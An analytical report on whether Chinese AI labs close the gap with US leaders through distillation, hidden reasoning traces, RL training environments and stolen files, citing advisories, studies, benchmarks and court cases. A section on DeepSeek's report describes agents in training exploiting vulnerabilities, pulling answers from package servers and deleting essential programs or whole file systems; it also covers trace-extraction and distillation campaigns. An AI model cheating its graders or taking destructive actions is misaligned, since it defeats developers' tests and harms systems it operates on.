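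On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu). MeriTalk reports that the agencies allege these companies have taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of how the companies develop models, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

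The advisory is mainly evidence about the Chinese models of 2025 and 2026, because most of the period it covers came after DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. A teacher model released after January 2025 can't have been used to train the first V3 or R1, though it could have been used to train their successors.

The quantity is also hard to interpret. Billions of tokens would be very little for pretraining, since DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion, but plenty for teaching a model to reason. The figure is consistent with distillation having helped, but doesn't show that it was the core of anyone's strategy.

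Anthropic said in September that Moonshot had relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. Anthropic had accused Alibaba of distillation in June. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from 30 September, describes an attempt, beginning in early July, to extract hidden reasoning. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI counted 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users and said people associated with Moonshot were central to the campaign. OpenAI also said that the attempts hadn't necessarily succeeded and that it wasn't sure a single group made them all.

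In July, Moonshot denied that it had made its Kimi K3 model by distillation, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell. The denial came before the detailed accusations of September, so it was not a response to them.

These counts differ greatly in importance. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to distill R1 into smaller models. Even if all of OpenAI's 16,000 requests had produced usable traces, those traces would equal 2% of that number. At the rate Anthropic alleges, Moonshot could have collected 800,000 exchanges in about 27 days. But those exchanges came from customers' requests, and many were probably too ordinary or repetitive to teach a model much.

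According to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?*, researchers from the University of Tübingen and other institutions looked for signs of distillation in the models themselves. They found that Kimi K3's reasoning on certain prompts closely resembled the hidden reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A model from DeepSeek and one from the American company Thinking Machines didn't show the same likeness to Claude Opus. The researchers wrote that their work "cannot causally establish distillation." Still, the result makes the accusation more plausible for Moonshot than for DeepSeek, at least where Claude's traces are concerned, which is a reason to treat the six companies separately.

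### How far distillation goes

The best public figures on distillation come from DeepSeek, which used R1 to teach several of Alibaba's Qwen models. Epoch AI gives these scores on AIME, on another set of mathematics problems (MATH) and on hard science questions (GPQA):

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
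| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

How much a follower loses depends on the test. On MATH, the 7-billion-parameter student came within five points of R1. On GPQA, a multiple-choice science test where guessing earns about 25%, the smallest student did only a little better than chance. Science questions require facts, and a small model can store fewer of them, however good its teacher is.

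DeepSeek also trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters by reinforcement learning alone, without R1's traces. That model scored 47.0% on AIME, while the version distilled from R1 scored 72.6%. At this size, learning from another model's traces worked much better than the student's own trial and error. The paper presents this as a result about small models, and DeepSeek still relied on reinforcement learning to make R1.

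The 800,000 examples averaged about 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion in all. At the $40 per million output tokens that Anthropic charges for Claude Fable 5.2, they would cost $160,000, which is trivial for a company that trains large models. But the buyer gets full traces only if the provider shows them. DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary training of the Qwen students on R1's text, which an outsider could do with any model whose traces are visible. Epoch AI gives a different account, saying that the students learned from R1's full probabilities for every token, which few providers would sell.

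Epoch AI guesses, with several caveats, that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs severalfold. Distilled models may do better on the benchmarks their developers had in mind than in general use, and OpenAI's "mini" models are often worse at recalling facts. Anson Ho would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities. The leaders can also use forms of distillation that outsiders can't easily copy. For example, Meta trained some Llama 4 models alongside a much larger one before the larger one was finished, so the smaller models saw as much data as the large one.

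A follower doesn't have to copy everything, though. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that a developer can target particular skills by choosing which questions to ask. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading American companies' industry body, says in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that a student model's abilities also depend partly on how many outputs its developer can get and partly on the compute available to train it.

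### What the trace adds to the answer

DeepSeek's student models had full traces, so their scores don't show how much worse they would have done with only answers and summaries. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, describes an internal study that tested this directly. OpenAI trained two versions of the same pretrained student on a teacher's programming and defensive cybersecurity work. One version learned from what customers normally see, namely the teacher's final responses, summaries of its reasoning, and its interactions with tools. The other learned from the teacher's exact traces. OpenAI wanted to know how much skill in cyberattacks the student would also pick up.

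The fullest press account of the results is OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*. After supervised training, in which the student imitates the teacher's text, the student given exact traces usually did better than the one given only summaries. After both had further training, the student with exact traces led only at the largest inference budget tested, where students could use the most computation while answering. With less computation, the student with summaries did better. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* identifies the further training as reinforcement learning, but says more loosely that the advantage persisted "at higher inference budgets." Neither report gives any scores, so the lead could be large or tiny.

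OpenAI concludes that protecting traces can limit how much cyberattack skill a student gains. It has an interest in that conclusion, because it hides its traces and wants other companies and governments to help stop distillation. It also found that the student trained without traces often did better than the one trained with them, which is easier to believe because it weakens the case for OpenAI's policy.

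One possible explanation is that exact traces teach a student model to reason at length. This helps if the model has enough tokens to reach an answer, but hurts otherwise. If this explanation is right, hiding traces sets a follower back most on long, difficult tasks, where customers will pay for a lot of computation. The reports don't show whether OpenAI tested this.

The study also doesn't measure what a follower would lose without any access to the teacher, because both students learned from it. Even the weaker dataset included summaries and a full record of the teacher's tool use. In agentic work, that record may contain much of what a student needs.

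Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, are more sceptical about hiding traces. They point out that researchers usually test a defence straight after distillation, although a real follower would go on to reinforcement learning. When they added that step, material that customers can easily get from current services improved a student model's reasoning as much as the full hidden traces did. They think that any defence that leaves enough information to reconstruct an approximate trace probably won't work. This would apply to summaries, and perhaps to rewritten traces.

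The two studies agree that reinforcement learning removes much of the advantage of seeing exact traces. OpenAI found that some advantage remained at the largest budget on cybersecurity tasks, while Javaheri and colleagues found that none remained for reasoning. Different tasks and budgets could explain the difference.

Outsiders have sometimes recovered hidden traces, and providers have then tightened their protection. In OpenAI's tests, the average success rate of one kind of recovery attempt fell from 54% against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November. If the earlier figure is typical, determined customers could get traces that were hidden from ordinary ones. The short lag of the past two years therefore doesn't prove that followers can manage without the traces.

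### What customers lose

Customers pay for the hidden text. Suppose a model writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning and 1,000 tokens of answer, and the provider charges $40 per million tokens for each. The customer pays 84 cents, of which 80 cents is for text it can't read.

A follower also loses a way to find mistakes. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that the trace is often the first sign that an automated agent is going wrong. A customer who can read it might stop the agent before it deletes something, instead of finding out afterwards. O'Shei concedes that traces aren't always reliable, and a summary keeps some of their value. But whoever writes the summary decides what to include, and could easily leave out a wrong turn that the model later corrected.

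The rewriting method described earlier is meant to avoid this trade-off by giving customers more than a short summary while making the text less useful for training. It would be a good compromise if the protection lasted through reinforcement learning, but the results of Javaheri and colleagues make that doubtful.

### If the leaders closed access

A leader can limit copying in ways other than hiding traces. OpenAI says it acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week, and that the pace rose sharply over the summer of 2026. A leader can also keep its best model for its own staff, or offer it only to selected organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April 2026.

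Withholding a model delays followers only if they depend on it. If a developer keeps a model private for six months, nobody outside can train on its outputs during that time, so a follower that relies mostly on distillation could fall up to six months further behind. The delay would barely affect a follower that develops its own methods, except that it would learn later what was possible.

Heavy reliance on distillation would support the argument that missing know-how keeps followers behind. Their short lag suggests that they already have most of the know-how, but a follower that distilled its model's abilities from a leader's model may not know how to produce them itself. That gap in its knowledge would become apparent once it had nothing left to distill. ChinaTalk estimates that China's lag would grow by about seven months without help from the leaders, which gives a rough idea of how much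 distillation matters, although the estimate counts other kinds of help too.

A longer lag wouldn't settle the matter, because distillation also saves compute. Suppose it cuts the compute a follower needs to a third. If compute efficiency triples each year and so does the follower's own compute, losing that saving would set the follower back by about six months:

log 3 / log (3 × 3) = 0.5 years

That is close to ChinaTalk's figure, and it assumes no missing know-how. Separating the two explanations would require observing a follower that lost access but could still buy plenty of chips. A quick recovery would suggest that distillation had mostly been saving it compute, while a slow one would suggest that it had been missing know-how.

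Closing access completely would also be difficult. R1's traces are public, and followers can learn from one another's open-weight models, though learning from models at their own level can't bring them up to the leaders' level. The stronger protection in GPT-6.2 may provide a partial test in 2027. If the result of OpenAI's experiment holds outside cybersecurity, followers that had been using OpenAI's traces should fall behind mainly on problems that need very long reasoning and keep up on other problems.

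## Whether agentic training can be inferred from outside

A customer who watches a coding agent can read every command it runs and every file it changes, but not the tasks, graders and failed attempts used to train it. A lab trying to copy the agent therefore has to build its own version of the training.

### One broken program

Suppose an online shop's software charges for delivery twice whenever a customer uses a voucher. The reinforcement-learning environment is a sealed copy of the shop's unfixed code, with a command line and tools for editing files. The task consists of a bug report and a grader, which runs the project's tests once the model has finished. One test, which failed on the unfixed code, checks that delivery appears only once on the bill. Another 200 tests, which already passed, check that the model hasn't broken other features, such as the shopping basket. An attempt scores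 1 if all 201 tests pass and 0 otherwise.

The model makes several attempts, say eight. Group relative policy optimization, the DeepSeek method mentioned earlier, gives each attempt an advantage A, which is its score R minus the average score of the group:

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − mean(R)

If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success gets +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. Training makes every token in the successful attempts more likely and every token in the failed ones less likely. A pointless command in a successful attempt therefore becomes more likely too, and correcting that takes many more attempts.

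The method also limits how far one group can change the model. If r is a token's new probability divided by its old one, the technical report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) gives the quantity to maximise as:

min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

Here "clip" keeps r within ε of 1. If ε is 0.2, there is no further benefit to raising the probability of a token in a successful attempt more than 20% above its previous value. A separate penalty discourages large departures from a reference version of the model.

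All of this is public. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of published work, lists many projects that use this method, mostly on small models.

### Tasks of the right difficulty

If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing. The same happens if all eight succeed. For a model that succeeds with probability p, the share of groups of G attempts that contain both a success and a failure is:

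1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Success rate | Useful groups with 8 attempts | Useful groups with 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% |
| 2% | 15% | 73% |
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 98% | 15% | 73% |

For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain gathered views from 18 people at AI developers and at start-ups that build environments. Several wanted the model to solve a task at least 2 to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time.

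The right difficulty for training tasks depends on the model and rises as the model improves, so even a complete list of a leading developer's tasks might not suit a follower's model. When DeepSeek tried 50 of its own synthetic tasks on several models, the best closed model solved 62% and DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp solved 12%.

Outsiders can't see how a developer chooses its training tasks, but the choice needn't depend on tacit knowledge, because a developer can run its model on each task many times and count the successes. DeepSeek kept only general agent tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts. A task that the model had a 1% chance of solving on each attempt would have a 63% chance of being kept. This kind of filtering takes a lot of compute and fairly little judgement.

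### Why long tasks are harder to learn

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step task without a mistake only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time:

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37
0.999^100 ≈ 0.90

This treats every mistake as fatal. Real agents can often notice a mistake and recover, so their success rates fall more slowly than this.

Low reliability also makes training less productive. On a 400-step task, an agent with 99% reliability per step succeeds 1.8% of the time, and 13% of its groups of eight attempts are useful. Raising reliability to 99.5% increases these figures to 13% and 69%. A follower whose model is slightly less reliable than the leader's therefore fails more often at long tasks and learns less from attempting them.

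Imitating a leader's transcripts can help a follower over this first hurdle. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, reports Anthropic's allegation that operators linked to Alibaba targeted agentic reasoning and long tasks. Nobody has independently verified the allegation.

But a follower probably can't skip the trial and error. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that trained models stayed ahead of untrained ones as the number of attempts at each task grew. If reinforcement learning only made a model's rare successes more common, the untrained model would have caught up given enough attempts. The result held for several training methods and base models, but the models had only about 4 to 8 billion parameters, so it may not hold for large ones.

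### What a finished transcript leaves out

When the trained agent later repairs a similar fault for a customer, the transcript shows a single attempt. A rival can't tell whether the grader accepted any repair that passed the tests or also marked down clumsy code. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the tests, though some involve better design decisions. The transcript also doesn't show the failed training attempts or which tasks the developer discarded because they were impossible, too easy or badly made. In the shop example, six of the eight attempts were failures, and the model learned from all of them.

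Transcripts also go out of date. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* argues that example transcripts are closely tied to particular tool versions, so a model trained on them performs badly when the tools change. The company trained its research agent by trial and error instead.

Defences against cheating are also hidden. If the copy of the shop's code includes the project's later history, a model could look up the real repair instead of finding its own. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to this kind of cheating as a key quality of a good environment, and one founder said achieving it takes "many many iterations."

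*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report from September, describes many such problems. During training, agents exploited recently disclosed software vulnerabilities and obtained answers from servers that supply software packages. Some deleted essential programs or even the whole file system. DeepSeek now restricts each agent's permissions and network access, and counts a crash as a failed attempt. Other developers can copy these defences, but a more capable model may find new ways to cheat, and its developer will discover them only by training it.

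A customer also learns nothing about the software that keeps the attempts running. DeepSeek needed millions of environments at once to train V4.1-Flash. Short attempts finish long before long ones, so chips would stand idle if training waited for the slowest. DeepSeek first tried launching extra batches of tasks at the start, but its training measurements fluctuated wildly. It then started a new task whenever all the attempts at an earlier one had finished, but a few slow attempts held everything up. The version that worked starts a new task once enough attempts have finished, whichever tasks they belong to. DeepSeek has published this design, so a rival can learn it without repeating the two failures.

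Leaders can't hide the program in which customers use their agent, so a follower can train its model in that program even though it lacks the leader's tasks and graders. DeepSeek, for example, trained V4.1-Flash in several versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's program for coding with Claude.

### What followers have built

By December 2025 DeepSeek had about 85,000 tasks for training its V3.2 model. Roughly 50,000 involved searching the web and 25,000 repairing software. The software tasks came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, which holds millions of bug reports with matching fixes. An agent installed each project, and DeepSeek kept a task only if the known fix made at least one failing test pass without breaking any others.

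Another 4,417 tasks ran in 1,827 environments that an agent had invented. The agent collected data on a subject such as travel, wrote tools for using it, and set a simple task with a solution and a program to check answers. Then it made the task harder. In one example, which is hard to solve but easy to check, the model has to plan a three-day trip without repeating a city, hotel or restaurant, and the price of the hotel determines how much it may spend on meals.

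Other followers have described their systems, usually in less detail. *Kimi K2* (2025) says that Moonshot generated agentic training data on a large scale and trained the model in real and synthetic environments. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) adds a method for splitting a complex task into parts that several agents work on at once. AI Proem reports that, for GLM-5, Zhipu built a system called "slime" that speeds up reinforcement learning by letting attempts and training overlap. The start-up Prime Intellect built its INTELLECT-3 model on one of Zhipu's open models and has shared the complete training recipe, so a newcomer can study the whole process without doing its own pretraining.

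DeepSeek used no new post-training algorithm for V4.1-Flash. It credits better tasks and environments with "essentially all of the observed gains" from post-training. Agents now do most of the work of building these tasks and environments. One agent chooses a software project and designs a task, and another installs the project and removes clues to the answer. Several others attempt the task while an inspector agent looks for errors and ways to cheat, and a repair agent fixes the problems it finds. DeepSeek also trains its model to write better tasks by rewarding difficulty and correctness.

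If DeepSeek is right, the most valuable know-how is how to build training environments, and companies are turning much of it into software. But some of DeepSeek's tasks come from work that its employees and outside partners did with earlier models. A new company has no records of such work, and a leading company with more customers can presumably collect more of them.

### Environments for sale

A follower can also buy environments. Start-ups build them for coding, office work and finance, and older data companies such as Surge and Mercor now sell them too. According to Barber and Denain, a task usually costs $200 to $2,000, and occasionally $20,000 for very complex software. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, while a good imitation of an office messaging program like Slack can cost around $300,000. At the usual prices, 85,000 tasks would cost between $17 million and $170 million. DeepSeek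 probably paid much less, because it generated most of its tasks automatically.

The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, calls Anthropic the largest buyer but puts its spending on coding and computer-use environments at tens of millions of dollars a year, with three- to fivefold growth expected in 2026. The first figure comes from a discussion and the second is an estimate, so actual spending could be very different from either.

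Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as ordinary ones, which suggests that buyers value keeping tasks from their rivals. But the exclusivity may not last long. AI Proem heard off the record that a leading company might pay $10 million for a set of labelled data that the seller can't resell for one or two months. Chinese companies then allegedly buy part of it for $1 million to $2 million. The newsletter couldn't verify this account.

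Knowledge that a vendor can deliver as code is no longer tacit once the buyer has it. But buyers still need skill to choose environments and train on them. One researcher at a leading developer complained of "a large amount of useless bad environments." A vendor's founder told Barber and Denain that companies behind the leaders tend to be more interested in training on successful examples, because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up. This is some of the most direct evidence that these companies lack know-how, though it is one seller's impression of its customers. The leaders are also building more environments themselves, partly to keep their training priorities confidential.

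Running the attempts may cost more than building the tasks. Mechanize, which builds environments, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 of compute on each task during training. DeepSeek says only that V3.2's post-training budget exceeded 10% of the cost of pretraining. If pretraining cost about as much as it did for V3, that 10% comes to roughly $530,000, or about $6 for each of the 85,000 tasks. DeepSeek may have spent several times the minimum, and a web search takes less compute than a long software repair. Even so, the two figures differ by a factor of about 400, which supports the view that followers can build environments but can't afford enough attempts in them. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) likewise attributes the major recent gains in capability to more compute for reinforcement learning.

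### Agentic tests and exams

If know-how for agentic training is hard to acquire, followers should trail further in agentic work than in exams, and in late 2025 some did. In DeepSeek's tests, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 94.5% on the AIME mathematics competition, close to GPT-5's 94.6%. On MCP-Mark, which tests whether an agent can use outside software, it scored 20.4% and GPT-5 scored 50.9%. MiniMax M2 did worse than GPT-5 on both, with 78.3% on AIME and 24.4% on MCP-Mark.

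DeepSeek-V3.2, released about a month after Kimi K2 Thinking, doesn't fit as well. It scored 93.1% on AIME and 38.0% on MCP-Mark. On Tool-Decathlon, another test of tool use, it scored 35.2% to GPT-5's 29.0%. DeepSeek says it hadn't trained the model on the environments or tools in these tests. Kimi's exam scores may also overstate its ability. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found Kimi K2 Thinking only modestly better than DeepSeek's older V3.1 in both mathematics and cyber work.

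By September 2026 the pattern had changed. These are DeepSeek's figures, in per cent, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and two Chinese models:

| Test | What it involves | Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Hard science questions | 93.4 | 92.9 | 90.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard expert questions | 56.3 | 43.5 | 36.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Work at a command line | 89.1 | 88.3 | 90.6 |
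| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 74.0 | 67.5 | 74.2 |
| AutomationBench | Office work | 50.3 | 46.7 | 54.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Harder command-line work | 43.3 | 17.7 | 30.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line work that needs expert knowledge | 51.8 | 12.6 | 31.2 |

The Chinese models are close to Opus 5 on one exam and three agentic tests, but far behind on the other exam and the two newest versions of Terminal-Bench. Two accounts of the remaining gap are close to the opposite of the prediction. DeepSeek says that the remaining gap in agentic work is on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on an open model from November, also describes expert-level science as the model's main gap, while the model's results on agentic tasks approach those of closed models.

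These scores have limitations. DeepSeek's comparison leaves out OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra. V4.1-Flash's own score on DeepSWE ranged from 65.5% to 74.2% depending on the program the agent worked in, so its 0.2-point lead over Opus 5 is too small to show that it is better. Followers may also do well on Terminal-Bench 2.1 because it is older, which has given them longer to prepare for that kind of task.

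Followers can improve quickly on the newer tests too. DeepSeek's V4-Flash scored 7.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and V4.1-Flash scored 31.2% about five months later. But V4.1-Flash is nearly twice as large, so better training environments can't explain the whole gain.

### Cyberattacks and a board game

The most careful independent estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in agentic work concerns cyberattacks. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months. On 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On longer exercises, in which an agent attacks a simulated network from start to finish, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out almost seven months earlier.

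One of these exercises has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. The longer lag on long tasks fits the prediction, but AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer long exercises. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it doesn't know how to do the next step or because it can't sustain a long plan. The lag had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so it shrank while the leading developers were hiding their reasoning traces and publishing little about their environments.

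AISI warned that open models might not repeat the large jump in cyber skill that American models made in April 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out soon afterwards, and AISI and CAISI tested it together. It had 2.8 trillion parameters, making it the largest open model at its release, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026). One test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets in turning a flaw in Google's Chrome browser into a working attack. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models averaged 76.2%. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The most capable models in the comparison took full control in 20 of 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. CAISI calls the results preliminary, and it had switched off the American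 models' safeguards to measure their full capability.

Yet Kimi K3 did finish one of the long network attacks. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, also found the model substantially more reliable over long tasks than earlier open models. Kimi K3 kept track of its progress and recovered from failed approaches, though it solved none of the problems in the hardest set. This agrees with the results in science. Followers seem to be learning to persist through long tasks faster than they are gaining expert skill.

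A timed version of the board game Risk suggests a longer lag. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026), Kimi K2.6 played somewhat worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model released 10 to 13 months earlier, and much worse than Gemini 3.1. But the game also rewards speed, and GPT-5.1 beat newer OpenAI models at it, so a low rank doesn't necessarily mean that a company is bad at training agents.

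The evidence that followers lag more in agentic work than in other work is weak. They trail most on tasks that are new or need expert knowledge, whether or not the model uses tools. Possible explanations include a shortage of experts to write and check tasks, smaller training budgets, and less knowledge from pretraining.

### How to measure the lag properly

A testing body such as AISI could time how long followers take to match a leader's scores on private tests. It would need several tests of each kind (short exams, long routine jobs and long expert jobs) and would have to run every model in the same program with the same token limit. If followers took four months to catch up on the exams and ten on the routine jobs, the know-how for long tasks would be a barrier. If they took equally long on both but much longer on the expert jobs, the barrier would be something other than that know-how.

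To find out what that barrier is, a vendor could sell the same 1,000 tasks to a leader and a follower, who would both train the same open-weight model with the same number of attempts. If the leader's version performed much better, the follower would lack skill in running the training. If the two performed equally well, the follower could repeat the run with its own tasks to see how much worse those tasks were, and then with ten times as many attempts to see how much extra compute would help. At the prices above, the tasks would cost at most $2 million, each ordinary run about $2.4 million, and the run with ten times the attempts about $24 million.

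## Whether stolen files carry know-how without the people who wrote them

A thief who copies a leading AI developer's files gets the tasks, graders and code that customers never see. How much the files help depends on which ones were stolen and whether the thief employs engineers nearly skilled enough to have written them.

### What a thief could take

These are judgements about a company that already trains large models. Nobody has tested them.

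| Stolen asset | What a competent outsider could do with it | What the outsider would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Run the model, distil it and train it further | The data, methods and practice needed to build its successor |
| Training code | Copy every setting and trick it contains | The data, the reasons for the settings, and often the chips and internal programs the code depends on |
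| Experiment records | Skip ideas that failed and see how much each success helped | Assurance that the results hold for its own data and chips |
| Design documents | See how the parts fit together and skip much of the planning | A working system, and details that the intended readers already knew |
| Environments and graders | Start training an agent in them almost at once | Compute for the attempts, and harder tasks once the model improves |

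Stolen weights would make an excellent teacher for distillation, because whoever runs the model can read its full reasoning traces and record the probability of every token. The thief could also keep training the model, much as Prime Intellect built INTELLECT-3 on one of Zhipu's open models, and that might keep it competitive for a while. But once the leader releases a model with a new design or better pretraining, the thief has to match it with its own methods or steal again.

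Training code can't leave out a setting the way a published paper can, because the program wouldn't run properly without it. The builders of the TEA laser, for example, failed partly because the papers didn't mention how short certain leads had to be.

Stolen records of failed experiments are more useful for improving on the leader's current model than for matching it. Suppose the leader tried 100 ideas and kept 10. The finished code contains those 10, so a thief who only wants to match the model can ignore the other 90. If the thief's researchers then look for the next improvement and think of 50 ideas, 30 of which are on the leader's list of failures, the records could save them 30 experiments. But an idea that failed with one data mixture may work with another, so they can't rule out every idea on the list.

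Environments are the easiest of these assets to use, but stealing them may not save much money. At the usual prices of $200 to $2,000 each, 10,000 tasks would cost $2 million to $20 million. If training on each task takes $2,400 of compute, as Mechanize estimates, the thief would still have to spend $24 million on compute. The theft would save between 8% and 45% of the combined cost of tasks and compute.

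### Linwei Ding and Google's cluster documents

The best-documented theft of AI files mostly involved design documents. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on clusters of Nvidia's GPUs and of Google's own AI chips, called TPUs. From the spring of 2022, he copied text from internal documents into the notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. The government counted 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News Service's *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. It claimed that 105 of the documents contained trade secrets. The alleged secrets covered the design of the chip systems, the software that lets chips communicate, the software that coordinates thousands of them, and a custom network card, according to the U.S. Department of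 Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

While still at Google, Ding founded a Shanghai company, Zhisuan, to sell software for running large clusters. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a company document that mentions his experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip platform and adds, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it."

Chinese companies and investors were less sure. The Wire China describes messages from the trial in which a recruiter relayed companies' reactions and a fundraising consultant relayed an investor's. Meituan turned Ding down for lack of experience in GPU research and development. (It later claimed to have trained LongCat-2.0 on 50,000 Chinese chips, so it evidently found the skill elsewhere.) Another company's technical staff pointed out that Google had built most of its own infrastructure and that its employees might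 not adapt well elsewhere. In April 2023, after Ding had copied most of the files, the investment firm Sinovation Ventures rejected an early version of his project. It wanted more detail on the implementation to judge whether the plan was feasible.

The two sides at Ding's trial disagreed about how much the files would help someone copy Google's system. A prosecutor told the jury that, according to the government's experts, the documents let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for a system that had taken Google more than ten years (Bloomberg Government, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*, 2026). Steve Novak, an expert for the defence, found it "very implausible" that anyone could replicate the system, or even parts of it, from the 105 documents. Both could be nearly right, because a team can skip much of the design and still need years to build and debug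 the system.

The defence also disputed that the documents were legally secret, arguing that more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of them and that patents had already disclosed some of the information. Presumably very few of those employees could have built a supercomputer, which suggests that reading the documents isn't enough to teach someone how.

Nobody has shown that a Chinese company gained any capability from the files. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding sent them to anyone or opened them after uploading them, although they said he uploaded more when investors asked for technical details. Zhisuan had two full-time employees and one part-time employee. It developed a software platform for training AI models, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*, but no public evidence connects that platform to a working cluster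 of Google's size. The case also doesn't show that the files were useless, because Ding had little time to use them before FBI agents searched his house in January 2024, about three months after he incorporated the company.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August, because the evidence didn't show that Ding, when he took the files, knew or intended that this would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The theft convictions stand, but Ding is appealing them, and the Justice Department is appealing the ruling on the espionage counts.

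On 19 October the US State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, although The Wire China reports that Ding signed an agreement to give it 7% of Zhisuan. China's commerce ministry said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets and came from its own long investment in research, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

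### xAI's lawsuits

Elon Musk's company xAI has accused a former engineer, Xuechen Li, and a rival, OpenAI, of taking its secrets. It sued Li, who had intended to join OpenAI, and obtained a temporary restraining order against him. The court found that xAI was likely to succeed, according to *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI*, a post by the law firm Beck Reed Riden. The finding was preliminary and did not establish that Li had stolen anything.

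In September 2025 xAI also sued OpenAI, claiming that former employees had taken confidential information, including source code for its chatbot Grok. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026. She wrote that xAI had identified eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, but no misconduct by OpenAI itself, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). On 15 June she dismissed xAI's amended complaint, this time without allowing another attempt. Reuters' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* reports that xAI had failed to show that Li disclosed its secrets in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin also held that asking a new hire about past work doesn't amount to encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over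 Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

Nobody has shown that OpenAI received xAI's code or used it to improve a model. The rulings don't settle whether the code would have been useful.

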